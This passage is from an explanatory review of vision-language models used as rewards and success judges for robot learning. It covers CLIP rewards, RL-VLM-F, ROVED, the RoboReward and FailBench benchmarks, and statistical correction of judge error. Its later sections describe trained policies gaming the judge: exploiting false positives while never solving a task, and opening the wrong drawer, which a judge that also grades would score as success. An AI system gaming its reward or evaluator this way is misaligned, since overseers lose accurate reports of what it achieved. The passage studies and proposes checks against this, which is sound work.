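Most of these poses have no oracle reward, so one author watched 100 episodes per pose and applied written criteria. Kneeling, for example, required both knees on the floor. An episode was a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The humanoid always succeeded at five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips 64% of the time, but never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

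Counting the episodes that meet written criteria gives better evidence than a single video, and the human judge was independent of the model that supplied the reward. But the judge was an author, and each figure covers only the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so we don't know how often training failed.

The reward also depended on details unrelated to kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it further to 100%. Three smaller CLIP models failed completely.

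### Comparisons from a model

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, took comparisons from a vision-language model instead of from people. They showed Gemini Pro, or GPT-4V for a cloth-folding task, two images of the agent's behaviour and asked how well each achieved the goal. A second prompt turned the model's description into a choice between the images. They discarded pairs where the model chose neither and used the rest to train a reward network and a policy with PEBBLE. Asking the model to score single images worked less well on all seven tasks.

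The researchers judged the policies by Meta-World's success check on three tasks and by the benchmark's return on the other four. They also checked the model's choices against the benchmark reward. The model was right more often than wrong on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the images differed more. On six of the seven tasks, agents trained on the model's choices did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons from the benchmark reward.

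They did better on one task, sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark reward includes points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

These results provide little evidence about style of movement. A single image can't show a gait or a backflip, and the researchers made the robot arm invisible in the Meta-World images to focus the model on the object. A follow-up, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), trains the policy directly on the model's preferences.

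### ROVED: cheap labels first

Large models label slowly. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 seconds per query for Gemini 1.5 Pro and less than 0.009 seconds for a small similarity model. The small model's rewards are too noisy to use alone, and agents trained only on them failed at Meta-World tasks. The paper's method, ROVED, uses the small model by default and sends uncertain pairs to an "oracle", meaning a more reliable labeller such as a person or a large model.

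It works as follows:

1. The similarity model scores every frame of two clips, and the clip with the higher total gets the preference.
2. The program checks this label against the current reward network. If the network gives the label a probability of $P$, their disagreement is $-\ln P$.
3. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, which changes during training, the program keeps the label. If it is above 6.9, meaning that $P$ is below one in a thousand, the program reverses the label.
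4. Pairs in between are uncertain, and the program sends some of them to the oracle.
5. The oracle's answers train the reward network and two small sets of layers added to the similarity model, so the cheap labels improve too.

The added layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this second training task, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, because the similarity model had learned only from clips of a poor policy.

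Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks. On most of them, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. The reduction was about 64% for pressing a button, 67% for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% for opening a drawer. Reusing a similarity model already adapted to a related task cut the number of oracle labels by 75% to 90%, in the best case from 25,000 to 2,500.

The oracle in these main experiments was almost certainly a simulated teacher using the benchmark reward, as is usual with PEBBLE, although the paper doesn't identify it. The paper reports no human labellers, and the researchers ran PEBBLE with up to 30,000 labels to set the budgets. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need 25 to 42 hours for a run of that size. In a smaller test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED needed half as many queries for similar or better results.

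The saving in human work could be smaller, because people may also find the uncertain pairs hard to judge. ROVED could also miss mistakes that the similarity model and the reward network share, because the network learns partly from the similarity model's labels, and pairs on which the two agree never go to the oracle.

### How often are the judges right?

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well 22 models estimate progress. Their benchmark has 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot, and each video has a score from 1 to 5 that a person has checked. Most of the source videos showed successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

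The most accurate model was RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this task. Its scores were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 1.61 for the worst model. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.37 on one set of videos and 1.49 on another.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that vision-language models often give the wrong answer when asked whether a robot succeeded, yes or no. The study tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, using each source's own labels. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5.

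The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, but a small part in a wide camera view may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Gemini's score rose by 2.3 percentage points when a model first located the important region and the program cropped the video to it.

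Five of the 13 models were specialised failure detectors, and all five did worse than the general models they were built from. The developers of one, RoboFAC-7B, reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

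Among the better models, the more common mistake was labelling failures as successes. Of 30 videos of staged kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 60% as successes and Gemma-4-31B labelled 27%. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but Gemma's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

Other tests give quite different error rates, so rates measured on one set of videos are a poor guide to another. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 robot videos. It accepted only 10% of the failures but rejected 34% of the successes. *TOPReward* (2026) used a model's token probabilities to score 279 attempts from one collection. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time.

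### Training a policy against the judge

In RoboReward, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate rewards generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from either a person or a model. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
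| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training an agent on rewards from a vision-language model can also fail completely. In a simulated experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the agent learned to exploit the model's false positives, so its reward kept rising even though it never solved the task.

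A partial failure is harder to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used the simulator to check whether the robot had opened that drawer or the upper one instead. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how different rewards changed these rates, in percentage points.

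| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a robot reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards appear to work when judged by success rate alone. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the completion signal.

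Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is hardly better than chance. This weakness didn't show in the overall figure because most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises a reward $r$ but penalises departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best new policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

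$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. A judge can therefore increase the share of wrong drawers even if it scores the right drawer higher, as long as it scores the wrong one well above the robot's usual failures.

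Researchers can check for this before training. They run the starting policy, label a few hundred attempts by type and see whether any undesirable type scores above the attempts it would replace. The check was right in all nine of the paper's studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. In one study, it predicted that a robot stacking cubes would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of this error rose from 20% to 69%. The check can only detect failures that someone thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

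The researchers also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position and rendered the images again before scoring them, so opening the wrong drawer did not raise the score. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9. The fix requires a simulator during training, but the policies kept their advantage on the physical robot.

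### Separate judges and human audits

If the model that supplied the reward also grades the policy, behaviour it wrongly rewarded in training also counts as success in the evaluation. The drawer experiment shows how this could reverse a comparison. Training with Robometer raised the average Robometer score by 0.137, while training on the completion signal raised it by 0.062. Robometer would therefore rank the policies trained with it higher, although they succeeded less often and opened more wrong drawers.

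A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In FailBench, the attempts misjudged by any two models overlapped by 28% on average, which suggests that combining models could help. But a majority vote of the best three models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone, and the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly. Robometer and RoboReward 8B come from different groups, yet both encouraged the robot to open the wrong drawer, so using one to check the other might not have exposed the problem. The simulator exposed it because it measured each drawer's position directly.

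Without a simulator, people can audit a random sample of the trained policy's attempts. Even a small audit can reveal a common failure. If a robot opens the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts, a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one of these failures. The auditors should record what went wrong as well as whether the robot succeeded, so they need a camera view that shows the mistake.

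### Correcting a measured success rate

An audit can also correct the success rate that a model reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for language models that judge text, with a formula from 1978 that works equally well for robots. Let $q_1$ be the share of real successes that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of real failures that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

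$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose GPT-5 judges 200 attempts by a new policy and accepts 38% of them. With the error rates from OSCAR, $q_1 = 0.66$ and $q_0 = 0.90$, so the corrected success rate is $(0.38 + 0.90 - 1)/0.56 = 50\%$. The same judge would accept about 16% of attempts by a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, and 60% by one that succeeds 90% of the time. Uncorrected scores are therefore too high for bad policies and too low for good ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

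The corrected figure is less precise than it seems, because the error rates are also estimates. OSCAR's error rates came from 50 successes and 50 failures. With the paper's formula for uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure of 50% runs from 31% to 69%. If people had judged 100 of the new policy's attempts and found 50 successes, the interval would be about 40% to 60%. When $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to judge the policy directly. Correction makes more sense when one set of human labels can be reused for many policies.

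The correction can be unreliable when the judge is weak or there are too few labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of $q_0$ for one film catalogue was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

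The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new policy as on the labelled sample. This can hold if only the success rate differs, but training against the judge can also change which kinds of failure occur, which can change the error rates.

Correcting a success test's results with error rates measured before training could make the estimate worse, as the drawer task shows. In one set of Luo and colleagues' experiments, Robometer's success test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer attempts. Suppose it also accepts 5% of other failures. Before training, 17% of attempts succeed and 14% open the wrong drawer, so the test accepts 19% of all failures. After training, 27% succeed and 25% open the wrong drawer, so the test accepts 44% of all attempts. Correcting that 44% with the pre-training acceptance rates for successes (73%) and failures (19%) gives an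 estimated success rate of 47%, which is further from the true 27% than the uncorrected figure.

The solution is to draw the human-labelled sample from the trained policy's own attempts. In this example, the labels would show that the judge now accepts 34% of failures, and the corrected success rate would be 27%.
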